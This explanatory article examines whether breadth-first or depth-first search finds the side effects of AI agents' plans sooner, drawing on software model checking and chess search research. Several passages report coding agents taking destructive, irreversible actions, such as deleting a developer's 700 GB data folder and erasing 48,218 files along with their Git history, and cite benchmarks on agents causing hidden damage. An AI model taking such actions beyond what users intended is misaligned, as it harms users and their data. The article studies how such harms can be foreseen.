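# Breadth-first and depth-first search for the side effects of an AI agent's plans

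## How consequences are searched, and when order can matter

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by acting on a computer or in the world, such as by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Today a large language model usually chooses the actions. Most actions change more than the user asked for, and those changes cause further changes. Before the agent acts, it or a separate system that checks its plans can try to list what may follow. The list can be built by breadth-first search, which covers every immediate effect before moving on to later ones, or by depth-first search, which follows one chain of consequences to its end before starting another. Whether the order affects which harms are found in time is an open question, and few studies have varied the order alone.

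The harms are common enough to be worth looking for. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 150 harmless-looking shell-scripting tasks, each with a hidden test for one particular kind of damage. The agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the damage. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run twice without adding the same text again. The agent's script avoids the repetition by emptying the source file. These rates do not measure how often agents cause damage in ordinary use, because the benchmark contains only tasks on which weaker agents had already caused it.

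### One task and the words for it

Suppose a user's disk is nearly full and an agent plans to delete a directory of old files. The goal is free space. A *side effect* is a change an action causes that is not part of its goal, and this deletion has at least four:

- Last year's invoices disappear.
- The directory's version history, which sat in a hidden subfolder, disappears too.
- A nightly script loses one of its input files.
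- A shortcut on the desktop now leads nowhere.

A *hazard* is a side effect, or a combination of side effects, that could do harm. The missing invoices may well be a hazard, but the dead shortcut is a side effect that hardly counts as one.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines side effects more narrowly, as unexpected and undesirable consequences that arise because the agent's model ignores part of its environment. The definition above does not require surprise, so an agent that foresees the loss of the invoices and deletes them anyway has still caused a side effect. But the paper's point about the model applies to every kind of search. A *world model* is whatever predicts the next state from a state and an action, whether a set of rules or a language model. If the world model does not include the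 nightly script, no order of search will find the script's failure.

Deletion is also a realistic example. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the 207 that described confirmed harm or a working attack, 39% involved deletion and 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. In 40% of the reports that made clear whether the user could undo the damage, the user could not. People choose which incidents to post about, so these percentages describe reports and not agents in general.

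Requests to tidy up seem to trigger destructive deletion. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) catalogs small changes to harmless requests that led computer-using agents into harm. Of these changes, 100 (22.9%) stressed a clean or minimal result, or a shortage of space, and ended in destructive deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (2026) describes a case close to the disk-space task. The developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked for a script to clear temporary files that other agents left behind. During a safety test of that script, the model freed 700 GB by deleting his data folder and a week's work.

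An *effect tree* is a diagram with the action at the root, its immediate effects on the first level, their effects on the second, and so on. In the example, one branch runs from the missing input file to a failed nightly script, then to a sales report that omits a region, then to a manager who orders too little stock. The *branching factor* is the number of direct effects each item has. The *horizon* is how many steps ahead a search goes, which is four here. The *budget* is the maximum number of items a search can examine. *Coverage* is the share of the hazards in the tree, or on one of its levels, that the search reaches.

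### Three ways through a tree

Breadth-first search finishes each level before it touches the next:

1. List every immediate effect of the action.
2. Go through that list and write down the direct effects of each item.
3. Once the level is complete, do the same for the one below, until the tree or the budget runs out.

Depth-first search goes down before it goes across:

1. Take one immediate effect.
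2. Take one direct effect of that, and continue down to the end of the branch.
3. Back up to the nearest item with an unexplored branch, and go down again.

Single-chain search drops the backing up:

1. Take one immediate effect.
2. Follow one effect per level to the end.
3. Stop, or begin a new chain from another starting point.

Single-chain search never returns to the alternatives it passed, however much budget remains. It is easily confused with depth-first search, which also begins by going straight down the tree but covers all of it given enough budget.

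Real-world consequences have no natural last level, so a depth-first search over them needs a limit. *A Topological Approach to Meta-heuristics* (Everitt and Hutter, 2015) compares breadth-first and depth-first search mathematically. Everitt and Hutter impose a limit because depth-first search could otherwise follow a single path through much of the search space. They also point out that breadth-first search may have to hold an entire level in memory, and levels grow exponentially with depth, while depth-first search of a tree needs memory only in proportion to the depth.

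Iterative deepening runs a depth-first search with a limit of one level, then starts over with a limit of two, then three, and so on. It therefore finds new items level by level, as breadth-first search does, while using little memory. However, it repeats work, making 448 visits instead of 340 in a tree with four levels and a branching factor of four.

People also follow these orders with pen and paper. The futures wheel, which Jerome Glenn invented in 1971, puts a trend or decision in the middle of a page, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and their consequences in further rings. Glenn (2021), in *The Futures Wheel*, distinguishes completing each ring in this way from following sequential chains outward, which he calls mind mapping. Bengston (2015), in *The Futures Wheel*, a guide for natural-resource planners, requires the group to finish all first-order consequences before starting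 any second-order ones, and all second-order consequences before any third-order ones.

### A tree of 340 items

An example effect tree has a branching factor of 4 and four levels, which hold 4, 16, 64 and 256 items, 340 in all. Each search has a budget of 20.

| Level | Items in the tree | Breadth-first | Depth-first | Four single chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
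| 3 | 64 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 256 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 340 | 20 | 20 | 16 |

Breadth-first search covers the top two levels completely and nothing below them. Depth-first search takes one item on each of the first three levels, then the four items at the bottom of that path, then backs up one level and repeats. All 20 of its items lie under a single immediate effect. That effect and everything beneath it make up 85 items, so the search would reach the second immediate effect only at item 86. If the first branch is the dead shortcut, the search stops before it gets to the invoices. The four chains, one from each immediate effect, reach every level but cover only a quarter of level two, a sixteenth of level three and a sixty-fourth of level four. They also leave four items of the budget unused.

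With a budget of 340, breadth-first and depth-first search each examine every item exactly once, so they end with the same set, as does any other order that leaves nothing out. The order affects only when each item is found.

Search order can matter when the diagram is not strictly a tree. Suppose the failure of the nightly script is both an immediate effect of the deletion and the last step of a three-step chain, and the search is limited to three levels. A depth-first search that keeps a record of visited items may follow the long chain first. It then reaches the script's failure at the limit, marks it as visited and explores nothing below it. When the search reaches the same failure again near the root, it skips it, so it never lists what the failure would cause. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this problem with a small graph, and note that a depth-first search without the record avoids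 it.

A small budget does not by itself favor either order. Suppose every item has the same probability *p* of being a hazard. Any 20 different items then contain 20*p* hazards on average, whether they come from the top of the tree or the bottom. With *p* at 5%, each order finds one hazard on average, and the orders differ only in which one. This holds even if hazards cluster in certain branches, provided the searcher fixes the order in advance. (A searcher who stays in a branch after finding a hazard there can do better when hazards cluster, but that is a different procedure.)

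To get a difference in the expected number, the probability has to vary with the level. Write *p*₁ to *p*₄ for the four levels. Breadth-first search finds 4*p*₁ + 16*p*₂ hazards on average and depth-first search finds *p*₁ + *p*₂ + 4*p*₃ + 14*p*₄. Breadth-first search therefore finds more when

3*p*₁ + 15*p*₂ > 4*p*₃ + 14*p*₄.

If 2% of the items on the upper two levels and 4% of those on the lower two are hazards, breadth-first search finds 0.4 hazards on average and depth-first search finds 0.76. If the percentages are swapped, breadth-first search finds more, with an average of 0.8 compared with 0.44 for depth-first search.

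Everitt and Hutter derive a related result for a search that stops at the first item of the kind it is looking for, called a "goal". In their simplest model, each item has two direct successors and all goals lie on one level. For a tree 12 levels deep in which a tenth of the items on level 7 are goals, their approximate formulas predict that breadth-first search examines about 137 items and depth-first search about 578. If the goals are on level 11 instead, breadth-first search examines about 2,057 items and depth-first search about 38. Rarer goals favor breadth-first search, as does spreading the goals over more levels in their experiments. These results fit a checker that rejects a plan as soon as it finds one serious hazard, but they fit less well when the user wants the full list.

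### When order can matter

The search may stop early, as it does in the table. This is probably the usual case, since effect trees get large quickly. Bengston describes a futures wheel on the aging of northern forests in the United States with 5 first-order consequences, 26 second-order and 122 third-order. A group that followed his rule and ran out of time after 31 items would have finished the first two rings. A group working depth-first would probably have spent the whole session on one or two of the five first-order consequences.

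Earlier items can also influence which later ones come to mind. The argument that every complete search finds the same set depends on the tree existing before the search begins. That is true for a program exploring a fixed diagram, but a person or a language model listing consequences makes up the tree along the way. Someone who has just spent ten minutes on the missing invoices may go on to think of tax audits and never of the nightly script. Similarly, a language model produces each item from input that includes the text it has already written. So two searches can both run until they turn up nothing new and still end with different lists.

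Bengston counts on this kind of influence, with participants building on each other's ideas as they watch the wheel grow. He also writes that going straight from a first-order consequence to a second and a third produces "lower quality insights". That may be right, but he offers no comparison to support it. Glenn, by contrast, has the group leader ask participants, before the second ring, to forget the item in the middle and think only about the consequences of the first ring. This could help them think past the obvious, but it could also make them overlook facts about the original action that affect what happens next.

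Search order also affects how reliable the predictions are. Suppose each predicted link from cause to effect has a 0.9 chance of being right, independently of the others, and an item is right only if every link above it is. An item is then right with probability 0.9 on the first level, 0.81 on the second, about 0.73 on the third and about 0.66 on the fourth. In the 20-item example, breadth-first search gives about 16.6 correct predictions on average and depth-first search about 13.8. Depth-first search also has a one-in-ten chance of getting every item wrong, because all its items depend on one immediate effect. In breadth-first search, a mistake about one immediate effect makes 5 of the 20 items wrong.

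How much this matters depends on where the serious harm lies. Bengston ends the exercise at the third level because anything further is "too tenuous", yet he also thinks the higher-order consequences may be the most significant. An uncertain prediction of grave harm can deserve more attention than a confident prediction of a broken shortcut. The figure of 0.9 is also only an illustration. If each link had a 0.7 chance of being right, a fourth-level prediction would be right less than a quarter of the time.

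Finally, a hazard may arise only when effects from two branches combine. If the agent deletes only the invoices, the user can restore them from the version history, and if it deletes only the history, the invoices are still there. Deleting both makes the loss permanent, which can't be seen by looking at either branch alone. In the 20-item example, breadth-first search produces 150 pairs of items from different immediate effects, while depth-first search produces none. The four single chains produce 96, including pairs from the bottom of the tree that breadth-first search does not reach.

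Someone still has to notice the connection when both items are on the page. Glenn gives an example from a wheel about the US National Security Agency's dependence on software, where "more control" and "less control" both appear as secondary consequences of different primary ones. He considers the contradiction useful because it raises a real question about how managers would react. But the number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 190 for 20 items to 57,630 for 340 items.

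A loss of this combined kind seems to have happened in September 2026. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relays a developer's account that the coding agent Claude Code removed 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The account comes from a Reddit post that its author later deleted. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the incident wrecked the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions, and left the file history unrecoverable. Zhong and colleagues explain that this can happen because Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete like any other.

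According to SC Media UK, the agent was rebuilding a test environment and mistook junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere on a Windows disk, for actual folders. It followed them into the live files. Its world model was wrong about the command's first effect, so listing the effects in another order would not have corrected the error.

### Four things that are not order

A search can run forward from the action ("what does deleting this directory cause?") or backward from a harm ("what would have to happen for the invoices to be gone for good?"). Backward search also has levels and branches, so it can go breadth-first or depth-first. Combining the two directions can save a lot of work. If each event has four causes and four effects, searching two levels from each end covers 40 items, and the searches can meet in the middle of a four-step chain that a forward search might need 340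 items to find. This saving applies only to harms that someone thought to name beforehand. A study that compares a backward, level-by-level method with forward chains changes both the direction and the order of the search.

The agent could delete the directory, compress it, move it to another disk or empty a cache instead. Considering more of these actions is a different kind of breadth from listing all the effects of one action. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the choice of actions using beam search, which keeps several partial plans and drops those with the lowest scores so far. In its tasks, a language model had to answer questions by moving step by step through a graph of facts. The study changed only the planning strategy and kept the model, agent design and scoring the same.

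As the tasks needed more steps, beam search gave a limited and short-lived improvement over picking the best-looking next step. Simulating each action's outcome held up better. The paper also proves that for any beam width there is an environment in which beam search discards the best plan at the first step. These results are good evidence that comparing more options does not make up for failing to look ahead, but they are not evidence against listing effects breadth-first, which is itself a way of looking ahead.

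*Checklists.* A checklist for deletions might include questions about whether another copy exists, whether other programs read the files and whether any of the folders are links. Those questions can add items to the tree that the searcher might never have thought of, whatever the search order. In practice, checklists and search order easily get mixed. Bengston mentions that a leadership team sometimes draws up the first ring of the wheel before the group meets, to save time and to make sure the key dimensions are there. If the group then finds more hazards with that wheel than with free-form chains, the reason could be the prepared ring rather than the search order.

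*Budget.* Methods that differ in order also tend to differ in how much they examine. A fair test gives each order the same number of items, or the same time or amount of text if some items take more work than others. This difference complicates Bengston's remark about chains. His forest wheel held 153 consequences, and a single chain through it holds three. If the wheel gave planners better insights, having about fifty times as many items to look at could explain that even if order had no effect.

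## Search order and the errors found by software model checkers

A model checker is a program that explores the states another program can reach and looks for an error state. A state is a snapshot of the program at one moment, including the values of its variables and the point each part of it has reached. An error state breaks a written rule, such as that the program never gets stuck. The checker starts from the initial state and works out every state that could come next, then every state that could follow those, and so on. A state often has more than one possible next state because many programs run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns running. If two threads are ready, either can go first, and some errors appear only when the threads run in a particular order.

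Software model checking allows the cleanest comparison in this area because researchers can keep the program, the error and the budget the same and change only the search order.

### Short paths and memory

Pelánek, Rosecký and Moravec (2008), in *Complementarity of Error Detection Techniques*, describe a procedure that most of these searches share. The checker keeps a list of states waiting to be explored and usually a record of the states it has already visited. It takes a state from the list, tests it for the error and adds its unvisited successors to the list. The search is breadth-first if the checker takes the oldest waiting state first and, with a small adjustment, depth-first if it takes the newest.

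Breadth-first search goes level by level, so it always returns a shortest path to an error. Short paths help developers, who have to read them to understand what went wrong. In *State Space Reduction with Message Inspection in Security Protocol Model Checking* (2009), breadth-first search found a flaw in a security protocol 5 steps from the start, after storing 112 states. Depth-first search found the flaw at the end of a 25-step path, after storing 264 states.

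The drawback of breadth-first search is its memory use. Yao and She (2025) measured this in *Empc* for symbolic execution, a related technique that runs a program on unknown inputs and follows both branches wherever the input could lead to either. After ten hours, breadth-first search was using more memory than depth-first search on all 12 programs they tested. On *make*, a tool for building software, it used 31.3 GB and depth-first search used 148 MB. It came close to the 32 GB limit on three other programs. The gap was much smaller on one program, where breadth-first search used 1.01 GB and depth-first search used 761 MB.

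Depth-first search can also be much faster when its target lies at the bottom of the tree. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024) used a model checker to test whether the log of a program's run fits the program's design. One sequence of steps that matches the whole log is enough to show that it does. One log recorded only the values of variables as eight databases agreed on a transaction. For that log, breadth-first search explored about 8,000 states and depth-first search explored 73. When the log also recorded which events had occurred, almost no choices remained, and both searches explored 35 states.

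### Stuck in one region

Depth-first search can use up its whole budget exploring the consequences of an early choice. *Towards Efficient Verification of Parallel Applications with Mc SimGrid* (Laurent, Jéron and Quinson, 2025) gives the example of an error that occurs only if one process sends its message before another does. A depth-first search that tries the opposite order first has to explore everything that could follow from it before trying the order that causes the error.

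One test used a standard exercise in which philosophers at a table share forks and each needs two to eat. If every philosopher picks up one fork, nobody can pick up a second and the program is stuck. With ten philosophers and a limit of ten minutes, only 4 of 100 randomized depth-first runs found this deadlock. A search that could jump to any unexplored branch after each step found it in 98% of runs, after exploring about 12,000 states on average. The unsuccessful depth-first runs explored more than 10 million states.

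The jumping search needs more memory than depth-first search because it keeps a tree of partly explored paths instead of a single path. It is also not breadth-first search, so the result shows the drawback of staying in one region but not whether finishing each level helps. Laurent and colleagues saw no clear trend on a simpler version of the philosophers program.

### Five hundred orders for the same program

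Even two depth-first searches can differ greatly, as Dwyer, Person and Elbaum showed in *Controlling Factors in Evaluating Path-sensitive Error Detection Techniques* (2006). They ran the model checker Java PathFinder on 16 test cases, each a multi-threaded Java program with a known error. All the searches were depth-first and varied only in which thread they tried first when several were ready. They ran the checker on each program once in its default order and 500 times in random orders, with at most an hour and 4 GB of memory per run.

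The number of states explored in five of the cases shows how far the results ranged:

| Program | Default order | Fewest in a random run | Most in a random run | Random runs that found the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping Barber | 36 | 28 | 39 | 500 |
| Allocate Vector | 20,352,435 (not found) | 43 | 484,132 | 500 |
| Airline | 6,942,672 (not found) | 148 | 4,842,487 | 469 |
| Piper | 6,377,527 (not found) | 402 | 4,905,845 | 43 |
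| Readers–Writers | 3,147,356 | 49 | 24,225,772 | 214 |

In eight of the 16 cases, the largest number of states was more than 10,000 times the smallest. For Readers–Writers, the ratio was nearly 500,000. Some of the longest runs ended without finding the error, so their totals understate how long a full search would have taken. But the range is also wide for Allocate Vector, where every random run succeeded.

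The default order sometimes did better than random orders. For Readers–Writers, the default order found the error after 3.1 million states, while the random runs averaged 13.6 million and mostly failed. But the default failed in six of the 16 cases, and in each of those at least 8% of the random runs succeeded.

Comparing breadth-first search with a single depth-first run can mislead, because the depth-first result depends on which branch the search happens to explore first as well as on the effect of going deep. In the earlier tree of 340 items, for instance, a different starting branch would have given the depth-first search a completely different list.

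This kind of luck can also make one method look better than another. Dwyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two simplified models of a communication protocol, in which the checker had found an error faster with the second model. With the default order, the checker explored 397 states for the first model and 218 for the second. They then tried 20 random orders. With one, the checker explored only 87 states for the first model, and with another it explored 703 for the second.

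Order mattered much less when errors were common. To measure how common they were, Dwyer and colleagues ran each program at least 1,000 times with random turns and calculated the share of runs that hit an error. When the share was above 90%, the checker usually found the error quickly. Every random run of Sleeping Barber hit its error, which helps explain why all the search orders did about equally well on it. When the share was below 10%, searches tended to be long and often failed.

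*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a tool that checks, one output location at a time, whether an optimized program computes the same results as the original. The tool found 218 of 226 bugs at the first location it sampled, so search order could hardly matter for them. The two rarest bugs affected about 0.3% and 0.1% of locations. A search guided by rules of thumb found them after 32 and 1,289 locations, respectively, but a sequential search had not found them after 668 and 9,083.

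When some random search orders are very fast but nobody knows which, a tester can run several at once and stop them all when one finds an error. In Piper, 8.6% of the random runs found the error within an hour, so twenty independent runs would have about an 83% chance of finding it in that time. Dwyer's group later tested parallel random searches and sped up error detection by factors of 2 to over 1,000 with relatively few processors. When the speed-up is greater than the number of processors, the total work falls too, because the lucky run ends early and the others stop with it.

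### Which errors suit which search

Pelánek, Rosecký and Moravec, working in Brno, compared nine search methods on 54 models of programs. They counted the states each method processed before finding an error and put the result in one of four classes. The best method for a model got class 1. A method that needed up to twice as many states got class 2, up to ten times as many got class 3, and anything worse got class 4. These are the average classes for five of the methods, where lower is better:

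| Method | All models | Mutual exclusion | Protocols | Complex models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Depth-first, fixed order | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Depth-first, random order | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Random walk | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Directed toward the error | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The searches in the first three rows differ only in order. A random walk is a single-chain search that follows one random path for 500 states, then starts again, and keeps no record of the states it has visited. Directed search uses an estimate of how close each state is to the error, so it requires a description of the error.

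Breadth-first search did badly here. On the mutual exclusion models, where processes must not use the same resource at once, it was in the worst class every time. The choice of models probably contributed. The researchers picked models with large state spaces in which even the fastest method had to visit thousands of states. This excluded errors close to the start of a small tree, which breadth-first search finds most easily.

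The methods also often succeeded on different models, which the averages don't show. In 14 of the 54 cases only one of the nine methods worked well, and in another 7 only two did. Fixed and random depth-first search have the same overall average but often did well on different models. The best method can also depend on which error in a program matters. Pelánek and colleagues construct an example with three target states. Breadth-first search finds the first quickly and the third last. Depth-first search can find the third quickly but will probably find the first late. A random walk reaches the first and third fairly soon but has trouble reaching the second.

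They had hoped to predict from a model's text, or from a small sample of its states, which method would work. They concluded that this was unrealistic, mainly because so much depends on the error. They advise running in parallel several methods that fail on different problems. This seems sensible for a checker with spare processors, but the advice does not cover how to divide a small fixed budget among the methods.

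Steering the search toward likely errors can make them easier or harder to find. In *Generating Counter-examples through Randomized Guided Search*, Rungta and Mercer tried a guided search that favors states in which many threads are blocked. On one version of Piper, random depth-first search found the error in 96% of runs, while the guided search never found it. The guided search kept only 100,000 waiting states to save memory, so it may have discarded the path to the error. In another checker, with a different estimate of the distance to the error, guided search on Piper succeeded in every run and random depth-first search in 7%.

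A search can also abandon branches early. In *Randomized Backtracking in State Space Traversal*, Parízek and Lhoták let a depth-first search back up at random before it had tried all the alternatives. On six of seven programs, the search with the best settings needed 1.1 to 44 times fewer states than the best existing method. However, they chose those settings separately for each program from 120 combinations, after seeing the results. Early backtracking can also miss the error. On one program, a search with general-purpose settings found the error in every run when it could backtrack early only beyond 50 steps, but in no run when it could do so beyond 20.

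### Breadth and depth on current software

*Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared breadth-first and depth-first search on 11 widely used programs, giving each run ten hours, one processor core and 16 GB of memory. Breadth-first search produced more reports of violations, such as integer overflows and invalid memory accesses, than depth-first search (896 against 775), but found fewer different violations once duplicates were removed (61 against 73). A third strategy, which picks a random path through the tree each time, found 81 different violations.

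Depth-first search was one of the five most successful strategies, and it also found six violations that the other four missed. Chen, Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the time it spends deep in the tree. Breadth-first search was not among those five, so the comparison does not show whether it found any of the six.

Yao and She had found a different ranking a year earlier. In their test on eight programs with a 32 GB memory limit, breadth-first search found 46 violations, more than any other existing strategy, including depth-first search, though their own method found 70. The smaller limit in the later study could have reduced the number of violations breadth-first search found, since it had used more than 16 GB on five of the 12 programs in the memory test. But the studies also used different programs and counted violations differently, and neither varied the memory limit.

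Chen, Xiao and colleagues also had language models mark lines of code that might contain a vulnerability, then steered the search toward those lines. With four of the seven models, this found 87 different violations. With the other three it found 54 to 60, fewer than the random-path strategy found without advice. Advice from a language model about where to look can therefore make the results worse, even when the search itself is exact.

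### What an agent has to guess

A model checker computes exactly which states can come next by running the code or applying the rules of a model. An agent about to delete a directory has to predict the effects, and may predict some that can't happen and miss some that will. Model checkers can miss errors too. The one that Laurent and colleagues used does not track direct reads and writes of memory, so it can't find errors in which two threads clash over the same memory, whatever its search order. But its users know about that gap in advance, while an agent usually has no list of what its world model leaves out.

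A model checker also has a precise test for errors, whereas the agent has to judge whether a missing input file is harmless or will spoil a sales report. If the agent wrongly dismisses the missing file, a search order that reached it sooner hasn't helped. The agent's predictions are also harder to check. Chen, Xiao and colleagues confirmed violations by running the programs again on the inputs the search had produced. An agent could try the deletion on a copy of the disk, but the copy would not show how the manager responds to the faulty report.

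Most of these experiments also stop at the first error. Like Everitt and Hutter's formulas, they are therefore less useful when the user wants a full list of hazards.

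## Nearby losses missed by selective deep search in games

A chess program can't stop at the first loss it finds, because it has to compare its possible moves and choose one. With limited computing time, it can search every continuation a few moves ahead or follow only some of them further. Programs that search only a few continuations deeply sometimes miss losses just a few moves away.

### Two ways to search a game

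*Minimax search* examines every sequence of moves up to a fixed depth. It scores a win as 1 and a loss as −1. If a sequence stops before the game ends, an evaluation function estimates a score in between, for example from the pieces each player has left. The search then works back to the current position, taking the highest score where the program is to move and the lowest where the opponent is to move. Each move's score therefore assumes the opponent's best reply.

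Chess programs usually combine minimax with iterative deepening, so they finish searching to one depth before searching deeper. They also use alpha-beta pruning to skip moves that cannot change the result.

*Monte Carlo tree search* simulates many games and builds its tree unevenly. Each simulation has four steps, which Baier and Winands describe in *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids*:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, follow moves that are already in the tree.
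2. Expansion: on reaching a position that is not in the tree, add it.
3. Rollout: play the game from there to its end, often with random moves.
4. Backpropagation: use the result to update the average score of every position along the way.

The most common selection rule is UCT, short for "Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees". It chooses the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*).

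Here *Q* is the move's average result so far, *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n* is the number of times the search has tried the move, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. When the opponent is to move, the rule favors low averages instead of high ones.

The second term grows when the search passes over a move, so UCT never stops trying a move completely, though it may try it very rarely. Suppose two moves have steady averages of 0.5 and 0.2, and *c* is 0.4. After 1,000 visits, UCT has tried the first about 990 times and the second about 10 times. The same happens at every level, so the tree grows deep along promising lines and stays thin elsewhere. With unlimited simulations, UCT's scores approach those of a full minimax search, but a real program has to choose a move long before that.

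### A trap with a good average

A shallow trap is a move after which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) numbers these traps by how many moves the forced win takes, counting both players' moves, so a level-3 trap allows a forced win in three moves.

Suppose a player has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has ten replies to each:

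| Move | Results of the ten replies | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine wins for the player, one loss | 0.8 | −1 |
| B | Ten draws | 0 | 0 |

A two-level minimax search examines both moves and all 20 replies, finds the loss and chooses B, but a search that averages the results of random replies rates A higher.

UCT would soon correct this mistake. Once it has tried every reply to A, it keeps selecting the opponent's winning reply, and eight more visits bring A's average down to zero. Longer traps are harder to detect because the opponent has to find several correct moves. If the opponent has 30 legal moves each turn and only one keeps the win, a random rollout plays all the correct moves once in 900 games for a level-3 trap, once in 27,000 for level 5 and once in 810,000 for level 7.

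### Traps in chess

Ramanujan and colleagues first checked how common such traps are. They took positions from 200 grandmaster games and 200 games in which a program played a third of the moves at random. After 47 moves, counting both players' moves, about 12% of the grandmaster positions contained a trap at level 5 or below, as did up to 15% of the partly random ones. They expected such traps to be rare in Go, where the result depends on territory across the whole board and a game seldom ends suddenly.

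They then let UCT examine as many positions as minimax would need to find the trap. These are UCT's scores on four chess boards, one for each level of trap. The correct score for every trap move is −1.

| Level of trap | UCT's score for its preferred move | UCT's score for the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | 0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

UCT scored each trap below its top-rated move, but by 0.01 or less at levels 5 and 7. To rule out too few visits as the cause, the researchers started the search inside the trap and allowed ten times as many positions as minimax needed. UCT then identified the level-3 trap. Its score for the level-5 trap stayed above −0.15, and it identified the level-7 trap in only some runs. At level 7, UCT spent nearly 95% of its time on positions deeper than the forced win it was missing.

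The evidence that UCT misses these traps comes from only a few boards, though it fits what happens in whole games. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2010), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman replaced UCT's random rollouts with GNU Chess's evaluation function. Even with 50,000 simulations, UCT was only about as strong as a two-level minimax search with the same function, so the function can't explain UCT's weakness. But minimax differs from UCT both in covering every move near the root and in scoring each move by the best reply to it instead of an average.

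Without chess knowledge, UCT did much better. It played 100 games against each of three minimax programs that scored unfinished positions with a single random rollout. UCT examined about as many positions as its opponent. Counting draws as half a win, it scored 74% against two-level minimax, 94% against four-level and 96% against six-level. Minimax could find every forced loss within its depth limit, but UCT still outscored it because minimax's scores for all other positions were so noisy.

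Averaging also makes early mistakes slow to correct. Ramanujan and colleagues built artificial games with two opening moves, a winning one with a poor average and a losing one with a good average. When the player's forced win was near the root and the opponent's was deep, UCT needed 560 simulations to settle on the winning move if its first samples favored that move, and 3,800 if they favored the losing one.

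They also derived how many simulations it takes to correct a low estimate of a winning position. If *n* simulations have given the position an average of *v*, raising the average to *t* takes *n*(*t* − *v*)/(1 − *t*) further simulations, all of them wins. After 1,000 simulations with an average of 0, reaching 0.7 takes another 2,333 wins.

### Better rollouts and solvers

Improving Monte Carlo search may make shallow traps less of a problem. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (Lanctot, Winands and colleagues, 2014) covers Breakthrough, a game in which players race to get a piece across the board. The researchers' rollouts took immediate wins, blocked immediate losses and favored captures of undefended pieces. In their experience, this was enough to handle traps in Breakthrough. They also wrote that an efficient program with random rollouts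 can handle shallow traps if it has a solver.

A solver records proven results alongside the averages. If the opponent has a winning reply to a move, the solver marks the move as lost, however good its average is. This corrects the averaging but doesn't guarantee that the search will reach the winning reply. Lanctot and colleagues did not report a direct test of how many traps their programs avoided.

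Baier and Winands tested programs that already had a solver and random rollouts. They added short minimax searches to one of the steps and gave each program one second per move. The table lists the games from most traps to fewest and shows how often the modified program beat the original. The researchers chose the best settings in trial games, then measured most of these win rates over 5,000 new games.

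| Game | Minimax in selection and expansion | Minimax in backpropagation | Minimax in rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch the Lion (a small chess-like game) | 76.8% | 73.1% | 94.8% |
| Breakthrough | 67.3% | 60.6% | Under 50% |
| Connect-4 | 53.6% | 49.9% | 72.1% |
| Othello | 50.8% | 49.2% | 43.7% |

The added searches had no evaluation function and could detect only forced wins and losses, so the gains probably came from finding nearby ones that the solver had missed. The gains were largest in the game with the most traps and absent in Othello, where traps appear only near the end. These results cast doubt on the claim that a solver is enough, but the experiments didn't test Lanctot's improved rollouts.

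Adding minimax searches to rollouts did poorly in Breakthrough because the searches took too much computing time. A one-level search at each rollout move cut the number of simulations to about 16% of the original. When both programs instead ran 10,000 simulations per move, the one with the added searches won 67.6% of games.

AlphaZero later made Monte Carlo search competitive in chess by replacing rollouts with a neural network's evaluations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) suggests that averaging evaluations helps because the network's errors tend to cancel, whereas minimax passes the largest errors up to the root.

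Selective deep search has still missed some results only a few moves away. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) describe a position in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, examined more than a million positions and missed a forced checkmate in five moves. They write that a conventional alpha-beta search would typically find it almost instantly. This is a single position and a missed win, so it doesn't show how often such programs overlook losses. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) adds a solver to an AlphaZero-type program to rule out losing lines and find forced wins.

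### When more search makes decisions worse

Lookahead pathology is the tendency of some searches to choose worse moves as they examine more positions. Researchers first found it in minimax search in the early 1980s. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) tested whether UCT has the same problem.

The researchers generated artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each of the other moves has a fixed probability of losing the win, called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 1, all of those other moves lose it. The researchers generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations.

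At a critical rate of 1, larger budgets led to worse decisions at every exploration setting tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per turn and UCT explored more evenly. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

The averages help explain why. Take a game with two moves per turn and a critical rate of 1, and compare the positions that follow a right and a wrong first move:

| Moves after the first | Winning positions after the right move | Winning positions after the wrong move |
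|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
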